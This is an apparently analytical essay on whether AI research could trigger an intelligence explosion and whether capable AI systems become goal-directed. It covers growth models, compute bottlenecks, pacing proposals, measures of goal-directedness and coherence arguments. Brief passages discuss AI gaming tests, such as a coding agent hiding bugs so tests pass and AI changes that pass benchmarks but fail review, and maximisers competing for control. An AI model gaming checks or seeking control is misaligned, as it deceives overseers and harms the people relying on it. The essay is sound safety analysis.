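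Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025) asked how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. In Jones's model this number is λ/β, which differs from r but passes 1 at the same point. They used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. They estimated about a 60% chance that full automation of AI research would compress more than three years of progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

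The range runs from well below 1 to well above it, which mostly shows how little anyone knows. The data also come from years in which the number of researchers and their computing power grew together, so it is hard to tell which produced the progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists the return to research under less steady growth as something economists still have to measure. Growth would be very unsteady if research were automated, since labour might increase a thousandfold while the number of chips hardly changed.

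### Whether computing power is the bottleneck

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes chips. If a company had a million automated researchers and the same chips as before, the researchers might spend most of their time waiting to use them.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose labour and computing power count equally, and labour rises 100-fold while computing power stays the same. If σ is 2, research output rises about 30-fold. If σ is 0.5, output nearly doubles, but no amount of extra labour would fully double it. If σ is 0, extra labour adds nothing.

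Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the spending of four leading AI companies. In their baseline model, labour and computing power were strong substitutes, so an explosion could happen without more chips. When they changed one assumption, to account for experiments needing to grow with the best models, their estimate of σ was about 0. Because the data came from so few companies, the result depended on the choice of model. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assumed that algorithmic progress depends on investment in computing power, which rules out a software-only singularity.

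So the crux is whether experiments on small models are good enough. Barnett (2025) compiled a list of 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much computing power each one took to develop. About half could have been developed with only eight H100 chips, which suggests automated researchers could get a lot done with modest hardware. However, the computing power needed for the more demanding innovations was doubling every year, and an idea that works in a small model can fail in a large one. Still, automated researchers might learn to design experiments that need less computing power, or to predict the results of large experiments from small ones, as is already possible to some extent with scaling laws.

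### Thorstad's critique

Thorstad objects that a claim as extraordinary as an intelligence explosion needs far more evidence than anyone has offered. Chalmers gives little reason to accept the proportionality thesis, and Thorstad thinks the same of Bostrom's version of the argument. In that version, AI's rate of improvement equals the effort applied, weighted by its quality, divided by the difficulty of making progress. The argument requires the difficulty to stay low as the systems get better, but Thorstad expects it to rise, because good ideas become harder to find and because a process with many parts can go no faster than its slowest essential part. Bales and colleagues agree that the thesis needs more support, but they think it is less outlandish than it looks, because a 10% gain could work indirectly, by giving human engineers ideas for a different system, and could take years of trial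 and error.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than its inputs. Computing power has grown exponentially for decades, while the ratings of chess programs have risen roughly in a straight line. Ord's discussion of measurement contains a good answer. Chess ratings are logarithmic, with every 400 points multiplying the odds of winning by ten, so plotting the odds instead would show exponential growth in the same record. Neither scale is the correct one. Whether there is an explosion depends on how much more research a better system gets done, which chess ratings don't measure.

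The burden of proof is where Thorstad's case is strongest. Since the estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, nobody is entitled to assume an explosion. They aren't entitled to rule one out either. (Thorstad was also criticising a stronger claim than step four, which requires only that AI speed up its own improvement.)

### Data, evaluation and slow experiments

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists a shortage of data, along with limited computing power, as something that could slow software progress. Training on problems whose answers a computer can check may ease the data shortage, but Ord notes that performance may plateau where no such check is available. An explosion might then greatly improve AI's abilities in mathematics and programming but change its other abilities little.

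Somebody also has to judge whether a change was an improvement. A March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* reports that the maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's automatic tests. The models that wrote those changes are out of date, but the problem affects any automated laboratory that relies on tests. Even if a system is only slightly better at passing tests than at doing the work they are meant to check, the gap could widen with each generation. AI also has a poor record at judging research proposals, which matters because choosing what to try next is a large part of research.

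Some experiments are slow no matter how well a researcher chooses them. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) simulated an agent that improves by testing hypotheses. When each test took 1 unit of time, an agent that always picked the best available hypothesis finished in 9.4 units. When each test took 100 units, the same agent needed 902. This result follows from Luuk's assumption that every test takes a fixed time, which is realistic for a drug trial or a new chip factory. This delay matters less for AI research, most of which happens inside computers, though a full-size training run still takes months.

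### How fast AI research is moving

AI companies now report large effects on their own work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark that tests whether AI can reproduce the results of published research. The success rate was about 20% in 2024, and fifteen months later the best systems had nearly solved the benchmark. Anthropic also reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that, on standard economic assumptions, this implies the researchers are more than twice as productive. The productivity gain is much smaller than the increase in code because code is only one part of research, and some of the extra code is work that nobody would have bothered to do by hand.

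*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the record, which covers 13 models. Perplexity is roughly the number of words the model is effectively choosing between. On these lines, its logarithm fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast.

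A feedback loop could produce a bend like this, but so could a backlog of human research. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then solved the problem, so it applied two years of ordinary human research all at once to much larger models. OpenAI's president had described the model that appeared around the time of the bend in the same way. If gw is right, the line should flatten again once OpenAI has used up the backlog. Nine months of data are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

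Loss is also only one measure of ability. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded. Conversely, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two broad indices of capability show no bend to match the one in OpenAI's loss, and METR's researchers have so far offered only a tentative explanation.

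Earlier signs of acceleration are just as ambiguous. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, but attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A new technique like this can speed up progress once without starting a feedback loop.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in AI abilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were the best in the world at the time. This fits an outside estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. A software explosion would need this kind of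 progress. But Genewein and colleagues report a threefold annual gain over a decade in which people did nearly all the research, so fast algorithmic progress doesn't by itself show that AI is causing it. Kaplan also still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which fits the view that it would be a bottleneck.

### Forecasts

Forecasters looking at this evidence disagree by more than a decade. Pachocki thinks AI could help bring a burst of advances in pretraining as early as 2027, like the one it brought to mathematics. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought earlier in 2026 that superintelligence was most of a decade away, but now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030 (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, November 2026). A simple model that Kwa published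 in February 2026 predicts that 99% of AI research will be automated by about 2032. In a debate that Patel hosted in November, the researcher Ege Erdil estimated about a 20% chance of an explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and gave a median date of 2040 for full automation.

Patel's change of mind had a lot to do with mathematics, where AI went from useful to dominant in a matter of months. How far AI research would follow the same pattern depends on the frictions above. A proof needs no experiments, and a computer can check it at once, while an idea for training a model needs chips, time and someone to judge whether the result is better. Erdil has long argued that computing power for experiments limits AI research, so the two forecasts partly reflect different guesses about σ. Even the forecast described as sceptical gives a one-in-five chance before 2029,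 which would be alarming in most other fields.

### Deliberate restraint

People could also decide not to let AI systems build better ones. Chalmers divides the obstacles to an intelligence explosion into situational ones, such as a disaster or a shortage of resources, and motivational ones, in which people or machines don't want to build the next system or actively prevent it. He thought the motivational ones were the most likely to stop an explosion. But when he discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the United States would not try to prevent such AI, because a foreign power might then build it first.

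By late 2026 some of the companies were asking for limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI's abilities should advance more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law that would make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own and has delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks.

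A wait like this sets a minimum for Ord's generation time, so if every company kept to it, it would rule out a mathematical singularity, though not very fast growth. A 90-day wait allows four generations a year and a 14-day wait allows 26. If each generation were 50% better than the last, four would multiply ability by about 5 and 26 by about 38,000. Large training runs currently take three or four months by outside estimates, so the 14-day wait changes little for now. It would matter only if the cycles became much shorter, and companies would then be most tempted to drop it.

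Pachocki proposed a different limit, under which companies would agree on levels of pretraining loss and not go past each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but pointed out that it would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning instead, which has its own safety problems. Companies could also use the pause to find better training methods, then advance faster when it ended.

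Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's September essay, agrees that the race between companies is dangerous but objects to letting the leading company design the rules. Amodei's November plan partly meets this objection, since it asks for legislation and outside testing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American, about an earlier appeal from Anthropic, that he saw "zero chance there will be a slowdown" because competitors such as Elon Musk would never agree to one.

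Giansiracusa is too certain, since Musk responded favourably to Amodei's September essay. But Bales and colleagues are probably right that restraint will be local and temporary without a global body to enforce it. Many supporters of restraint don't want the loop to stop. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes one signer of a July 2026 letter on pacing who had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's.

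### If there is no explosion

Even if r is below 1 and the loop can't sustain itself, it can still speed up progress a great deal. In the growth model, when r is 0.8, efficiency rises 32-fold in five years even with no new chips. If computing power also grows at a steady rate, efficiency eventually grows λ/(β − λ) times as fast as computing power. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.7, which give r = 0.8, each doubling of computing power would raise efficiency nearly sixfold. If people did all the research, doubling the number of researchers would raise it by only about 64%.

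Ord makes a similar point about danger. If AI made research ten times as fast and changed nothing else, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human rate, and governments and safety researchers would have a tenth of the time to respond. Chalmers says that a limited gain in intelligence, combined with a large gain in speed, would have some of the same effects as an intelligence explosion.

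The other routes to superintelligence would also remain open, so mainly the timing would change. Slower progress would give people more chances to notice a fault in one generation of AI and correct it before the next, and a company a few months ahead would be less likely to leave every rival far behind.

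## What goal-directedness is and how it is measured

However capable AI becomes, the argument also depends on step five, the claim that such systems will be goal-directed. Defenders of this claim usually give three reasons: customers will pay for systems that pursue objectives, training may produce such systems whether or not anyone wants them, and coherence arguments suggest that a system that avoids certain losses behaves as if it maximised something.

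Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that these reasons may not all concern the same property. Customers may want one kind of goal-directedness, training may produce another, and the theorems may describe a third. The danger may require yet another kind, a drive strong enough to make a system compete for control of everything that affects its goal. Someone could therefore prove that capable systems will be goal-directed without showing that they will be dangerous.

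### Utility maximisers and pseudo-agents

The most precise meaning of goal-directedness is utility maximisation. A utility function gives every outcome a number, and a utility maximiser always does whatever it expects to produce the highest number. Grace accepts that such a system would be dangerous whichever of many different goals it had, because control over almost anything could raise the number a little.

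Nothing physical is a perfect utility maximiser, since comparing every possible course of action would take an impossible amount of computing. Grace calls systems that push towards a goal without being utility maximisers "pseudo-agents", and places them on a spectrum. An ordinary thermostat is at one end, and a slightly better one might also open and close the windows. A system far along the spectrum would keep the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit by upgrading the house, paying for research and building a mining empire, and people are somewhere between that system and the thermostat.

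"Weak pseudo-agents" make an outcome more likely while acting even less like maximisers than people do. Grace imagines a house-tidying robot that runs on a huge number of reflexes, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It might keep the house very tidy, but it wouldn't look for a new way to tidy if somebody moved the cupboards, and it has no reflex that would lead it to improve itself.

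Customers might prefer something near this weak end. They want to hand over an objective and let the system work out the steps, which takes some goal-directedness, but they don't want the side effects of a system that pursues the objective by any means. Grace notes that employers often prefer people who predictably follow rules to people who help the company in unforeseen ways. This is a good reason to doubt that markets favour extreme maximisers, as long as the side effects show up early, because customers can't avoid a fault that appears only after the system has more power than it had when they tried it out.

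### Assigned tasks, lasting goals and maximisation

When people say that an AI model has a goal, they often mean only that someone gave it a task. A model books a train because the user asked it to, and it no longer has that goal once the train is booked. A goal of the model's own would last from one task to the next and explain behavior that nobody asked for. For example, a model might keep finding ways to promote the same brand of coffee, whether it is translating letters, fixing programs or planning holidays.

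Maximising a goal is also different from having a lasting one. A stamp collector has a lasting goal but still stops for dinner and pays for the stamps. A route planner finds the shortest possible route and takes nothing else into account, but it has no goal once it has given the answer.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes the Functional Intentionality Test, which grades how firmly a system holds a goal. At level 0, a system only reacts. At level 1, it can restate its goal, but people can easily redirect it. At level 2, it keeps the goal within a single context or over a short period. An agent could therefore do a day's programming very well and still get no higher than level 2. A high grade is not always desirable, because the firmness that protects an agent from a hacker's instructions could also make the agent harder for its operator to correct.

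### Attributing goals in order to predict behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett showed how to attribute goals to a machine without attributing feelings to it. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. An opponent taking the physical stance would trace the electricity through the circuits, and one taking the design stance would work through the program's instructions. Neither method is practical against a good chess computer. An opponent taking the intentional stance assumes that the computer has certain information and the goal of winning, then works out the most rational move.

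Dennett claims only that this method works, not that the computer really has desires. The method also works for a mouse that can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another.

But people can describe almost anything this way, including a falling stone that "wants" to reach the ground. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, reply that the stone's supposed wish doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, while Newton's laws do. They turned this kind of comparison into a test. A "device" description specifies what a system does in response to each input, and an "agent" description specifies a goal and assumes that the system usually picks the best action for it. If the two kinds of description start out equally probable, then

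P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device).

Here M_agent is the probability of the observed behaviour under the agent descriptions taken together, and M_device is its probability under the device descriptions taken together. If the behaviour is nine times as probable under the agent descriptions as under the device descriptions, the system has a 90% chance of being an agent.

Simple descriptions can be given more initial weight than complicated ones. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple. The network that proposes moves for AlphaGo is clearly an agent by this standard, even though it doesn't need to look ahead to play well. A mechanical description of it would be a vast list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

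Grace's house-tidying robot might also pass as an agent on this test, since "it wants the house tidy" is shorter than a list of its reflexes. Observers could tell it apart from a goal-directed robot only after someone moved the cupboards. Any test done in familiar surroundings has this weakness, which matters because the danger argument is about what systems do in new circumstances.

*Understanding Artificial Agency* (Dung, 2025) distinguishes habitual from goal-directed control. A system under habitual control has learned which actions tend to work in which situations, while a system under goal-directed control represents outcomes, how much each is worth, and which actions lead to them. Psychologists can tell the two apart in rats by training them to press a lever for food and then making the food worthless to them. A rat acting from habit keeps pressing for a while, but a goal-directed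 rat stops.

Goal-directedness is one of Dung's five dimensions of agency. The others are autonomy (acting without a prompt, and learning), efficacy (affecting the world without someone else's help), planning, and intentionality (acting for reasons). A bacterium has a little goal-directedness, autonomy and efficacy, but no planning or intentionality. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, can plan and reason but has little efficacy. ChatGPT, as Dung describes it, predicts text well but waits for a prompt and can only produce text. A company could remove both limits by connecting the same model to tools and a timer.

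Some philosophers set a much stricter standard for agency. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes the enactivist view that only systems that maintain themselves as living things do can be agents. On this view, current language models don't qualify. Enactivists may be right about that sense of the word, but a system can fail their standard and still outperform people at a task, as chess programs do.

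### A formal measure

Dennett's idea also leads to a number. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It measures how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. In symbols,

MEG_U(π) = max over π* of E_π [ Σ ( log π*(D | s) − log(1/|D|) ) ], summed over every decision D.

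- U is the utility function that represents the suspected goal.
- π is the system's actual policy, meaning the probability with which it takes each action in each situation.
- s is what the system can observe when it makes decision D, and |D| is the number of options it has.
- π* is a model of how a system pursuing U would behave. For each level of success at U, there is one such model, which is as random as it can be while still succeeding that often. The "max" picks the model that predicts best.
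- E_π is the average over what the system actually does.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and moves one way or the other. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The models then all have the form "go towards the cheese with probability p". If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best model has p = 0.8, and

MEG = 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

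A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that chooses at random scores 0. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 20% of the time scores 0.19, the same as one that goes towards it 80% of the time, because its avoidance is just as predictable as the other's pursuit.

The score measures the strength of the evidence for goal-directedness. If the first mouse gets the cheese in eight trials out of ten, that record is about seven times as probable under the 80% model as under coin-tossing. For a mouse with a perfect record, a 100% model raises the factor to 1,024. Longer tasks with more options allow higher scores, so a chess program's score isn't directly comparable to a mouse's.

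This also makes easy goals hard to detect. MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a small simulated world where an agent has to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff. When they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four along each edge, the agent still behaved optimally, but its score for that goal fell because less careful behaviour would also have succeeded. Similarly, an AI would show little sign of having a goal that almost any behaviour would achieve.

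The choice of what to measure matters even more. If a system always does the same thing in the same situation, it perfectly "maximises" a utility function that rewards exactly those actions. MEG can avoid this trivial result by considering only goals about the system's effects. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very informative. They also warn that a system can score low because nobody thought to test for its real goal, as a mouse looking for warmth would if it were tested only for seeking cheese.

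The measure also can't always be used to distinguish an end from a means. Suppose the only way the mouse's choices affect whether it gets the cheese is by affecting where it ends up. Then the mouse scores at least as high for reaching that place as for getting the cheese.

### Measurements on language models

A system that fails at a task may lack the ability or may not be using it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated the two by comparing each model with what its own abilities allowed:

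goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

In one task, the model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. The blocks were 5 to 10 centimetres high, and the model could measure as often as it liked, but every measurement contained a random error. A separate task, in which the model only had to estimate the height of one block, showed how accurately it could measure. The researchers then simulated the towers it would have built if it had made full use of that ability. The score is the model's actual improvement over random towers divided by the simulated improvement. For example, if random towers averaged 15 centimetres, simulated towers 17 and the model's actual towers 16.5, the model would score 1.5/2, or 0.75.

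Researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025. No model was clearly using its full ability on the tasks that involved measuring, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model measured less when measuring was only the first part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and went ahead without doing it. In another test, telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they remained below the level its abilities allowed.

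The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the tasks, so the score probably reflects a general trait of each model. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short, which would compete with careful measuring. A low score may therefore not reflect a lack of goals. These models are well behind the best of late 2026, which can work through much longer tasks and so probably use their abilities more fully. The study also measured only the pursuit of assigned goals, so a perfect score would not show that a model had any lasting goal of its own.

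Looking inside a model can show whether it represents its goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the open model GPT-OSS-20B by having it move through grids to a goal square, one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open floors to mazes. Every move was optimal on open floors, as were about two-thirds of moves in the densest mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout.

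When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, which was now useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In another test, with two equally short routes, it passed through the square with the useless key 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from games to associate keys with progress, and that this association competed with its instructions. A model that is good at an assigned task can therefore still be drawn towards something nobody asked for.

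They also trained small networks, called probes, to read the grid from the model's internal activity. The probes identified about 70% of squares correctly and usually placed the goal within two steps of its real position. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 58% would have been right on the grid the probes recovered. Many mistakes may therefore have come from the model representing the grid inaccurately rather than from a failure to pursue the goal.

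This is suggestive, but even a wrong map would make some mistakes look optimal by chance, since one or two of the four possible moves are often optimal. The recovered maps also matched the model's moves slightly less well than the real grid did (82.5% against about 87%). When the researchers altered the model's internal activity, its choices changed only if they altered every layer at once. They have found information about the goal inside the model but have not yet shown how that information produces the model's moves.

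Other researchers have looked at what models write about their goals. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) examined 946 plans that models wrote while playing the board game Risk. Gemini mentioned the conditions for winning in 58.5% of its plans, Claude in 3.1% and GPT-5.1 in 0.4%. Players gained an average of 5.2 territories on turns when their plans mentioned these conditions, compared with 4.1 on other turns. But Gemini mentioned winning more often when it already held more territory, so its position may explain some of the difference. A model can also try to win without writing about it.

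### Whether goals are in the eye of the observer

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. For example, a mouse going after a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese (perhaps even cream cheese), or just to stop being hungry, and the same behaviour may fit several of these goals. If a second mouse competes for the cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and the calculations soon become impractical. They conclude that a measurement describes how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

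Probing doesn't settle the matter, in their view, because different systems can pursue the same goal by different internal means. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks on one of two tasks and then trained a probe to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probe did no better than chance. (Arghal and colleagues read the activity of a single model, which is an easier problem, so the two results are compatible.)

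Some mathematical work takes a similar view. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) treats describing a system in terms of goals as a perspective an observer can choose to take. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) adds that there are usually many ways to interpret a system as an agent, and questions whether anyone can distinguish agents from non-agents, even in principle.

One reply, from *The Veto Variable* (2026), is that a formal measure makes its interpretation explicit by scoring behaviour relative to a named goal. Anyone who chooses the same goal, surroundings and variables will get the same score for the same behaviour. Speed is also relative but still a matter of fact. A train passenger can be stationary relative to the seat and moving at 200 kilometres an hour relative to the track. Dung likewise holds that the patterns in a system's behaviour are objective, even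 if people only notice them when they look for goals.

Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions, but they would rather watch how systems behave in realistic simulations. That is sensible, though no simulation covers every situation a system will meet. An observer still has to guess the system's goal to predict what it will do in the others.

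The part of their objection about rival goals is harder to answer. A coding agent that aims to fix bugs and one that aims to make the tests pass will behave alike until they meet a bug that is easier to hide than to fix, so no earlier measurement of their behaviour can distinguish them. This is a serious problem for certifying that an agent has the right goal. But it gives little reason to think that the agent has no goal, since both descriptions predict that it will keep working until the tests pass.

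## Whether capable systems become goal-directed

Companies may build goal-directed systems because customers ask for them. There are also two arguments that capable systems would acquire goals even if nobody set out to build an agent. The coherence argument is that a system without consistent goals wastes resources, so a capable system will end up with consistent ones. The training argument is that if developers reward a system for its results, it may learn to pursue results.

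### The money pump

Suppose a system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a dollar to swap what it has for something it prefers. If it starts with A, a trader can offer it C for A and a dollar, then B for C and a dollar, then A for B and a dollar. The system will accept every offer and end up with A again, three dollars poorer, and the trader can then repeat the cycle.

Philosophers call this a money pump. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky (2019) calls the system's strategy "dominated" because another strategy, such as refusing every trade, would certainly have left it better off. The loss can also happen without a trader. In an example from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley and San Francisco to San Jose will keep taking taxis between the three cities, losing time on every trip.

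Any consistent ranking of the options is enough to avoid a money pump. Three options can be ranked without ties in six ways, and a system with any of these rankings would stop paying for a series of trades that returns it to the option it started with.

The expected-utility theorem, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s, extends this idea to gambles. It assumes that a system's preferences meet four conditions:

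- Completeness: given any two options, the system prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- Independence: adding the same chance of the same third outcome to two gambles doesn't change which one it prefers.

The theorem shows that there is then a utility function u such that the system always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, Σ p(x) · u(x), where p(x) is the probability of outcome x. For example, suppose a system likes A best and C least, and finds B exactly as good as a 70% chance of A with a 30% chance of C. If we set A's utility at 1 and C's at 0, B's must be 0.7. These three numbers determine the system's preference between any two gambles over A, B and C. For instance, it prefers an even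 chance of A or C (0.5) to a 60% chance of B with a 40% chance of C (0.42).

Bales and colleagues set out how this becomes an argument about AI. Systems that don't behave like expected-utility maximisers are exploitable, and sufficiently advanced AI won't be exploitable. It will therefore behave like an expected-utility maximiser, and so it will have goals. Critics have challenged each step of this argument.

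### Whether any behaviour would count

Imagine a robot that does nothing but twitch on the floor. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that even this robot maximises a utility function. If h is everything that has happened so far and a is an action, the function is

U(h, a) = 1 if the robot would in fact do a after h, and 0 otherwise.

Every possible system can be described as maximising some utility function, including systems that are neither goal-directed nor dangerous. So the fact that a system maximises some utility function doesn't show that it is goal-directed or dangerous.

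The recipe works because it treats whole histories as outcomes. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. They have spent money to end up where they started, but they wanted the trip. If a system can care about whole histories, it might likewise want any sequence of actions that brings it back to where it started. If it cares only about the state of the world at a given moment, paying to return to the same state is a waste. But the theorem gives no reason to think that an AI system would care only about momentary states.

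Grace accepts Shah's logic but still thinks coherence matters, because the question is which behaviour is likely, not which is possible. In one example, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 one that adds morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for something no better than the $5 membership. An observer could say that the program wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. But if it actually has separate preferences for better memberships and for saving money, and weighs them differently each time, it has a reason to change.

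A system's internal workings can therefore matter even when its behaviour looks fine. Grace describes two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is enjoying sitting there, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second will probably drive off once the couple agrees.

Inconsistent systems might correct themselves, their makers might correct them, or they might lose out to more consistent competitors. Grace expects a corrected system to have much the same goals as the original and to pursue them more effectively, because it will waste less. For example, a system that values a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones will probably settle on about twelve, and is unlikely to develop an unrelated goal.

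Nobody knows how strong this pressure toward consistency is. It has not made people consistent, as a problem from the economist Maurice Allais shows. Many people would rather have a million dollars for certain than an 89% chance of a million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of a million removed from both options, so no utility function fits both answers. People with such inconsistent preferences are still capable of building bridges and running governments.

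Correcting one inconsistency may also leave others in place. Grace later gave the example of a creature that prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. Suppose it notices the inconsistency involving oranges and decides to value oranges and pears equally. It still prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears, and pears to apples, so a trader can still exploit it through a cycle of trades.

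Defenders can also reply to Shah that training would rarely produce a system that prefers going in circles, because developers score systems on outcomes such as games won or money earned. This seems right, but the reply rests on how systems are trained, and the theorem adds little to it.

### Systems with gaps in their preferences

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes the first step of the argument. Thornley argues that no theorem shows that anything other than an expected-utility maximiser is liable to pursue dominated strategies, though people often cite theorems as showing this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows what follows if a system's preferences meet the four conditions, but not that a system loses anything by breaking them.

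Completeness is the easiest condition to doubt. Suppose a system has no preference between a beach holiday and a mountain holiday. If it were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the beach holiday would make it prefer the beach. But its preferences may be incomplete, so that it still prefers neither holiday even with the extra dollar. Many people have this kind of gap in their preferences between two very different careers.

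A trader might try to exploit the gap. The system starts with the beach holiday and a dollar, and agrees to swap them for the mountain holiday because it prefers neither option. For the same reason, it then agrees to swap the mountain holiday for the beach holiday without the dollar, so it has lost a dollar.

The system can avoid this by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. It has given up the beach holiday with the dollar, so it refuses the beach holiday without the dollar and keeps the mountain holiday. Its preferences still have a gap, but the trader has gained nothing.

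One commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* replied that the theorems are real and that completeness is a reasonable assumption, and challenged Thornley to describe a capable, useful system without complete preferences. Such a system doesn't seem very hard to describe. Comparing every pair of options might take it too much computation, or it might learn its preferences from people, whose preferences have gaps. A gap could also be useful, since a system with no preference between running for a long time and running for a short time would have no reason to give anything up to stay on.

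Defenders have a better objection to the rule itself. The system has to remember what it has turned down, so two copies with the same preferences may choose differently if they received different offers in the past. Complete preferences might be simpler. But simplicity is a much weaker reason to have them than the threat of certain loss, and it applies only if someone or some training process selects for the simplest design.

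Bales and colleagues also cite a paper by Bales alone, who agrees with Thornley that the link between avoiding exploitation and maximising expected utility is less direct than simple versions of the argument assume. A system that is open to exploitation may also never be exploited, because a money pump needs someone who knows the system's preferences, can supply all the options and wants the money. A program that sorts a library's catalogue may never encounter such a person. If it did, it could stop trading after one round without changing its other preferences. But a program that trades shares constantly faces opponents who look for its mistakes.

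Omohundro's taxi example partly answers the objection that inconsistent preferences do harm only when someone exploits them, because the system in the example wastes money by itself. But removing an inconsistency also uses resources, so a capable system may reasonably keep one that wastes less than removing it would use.

### How training on results could produce goals

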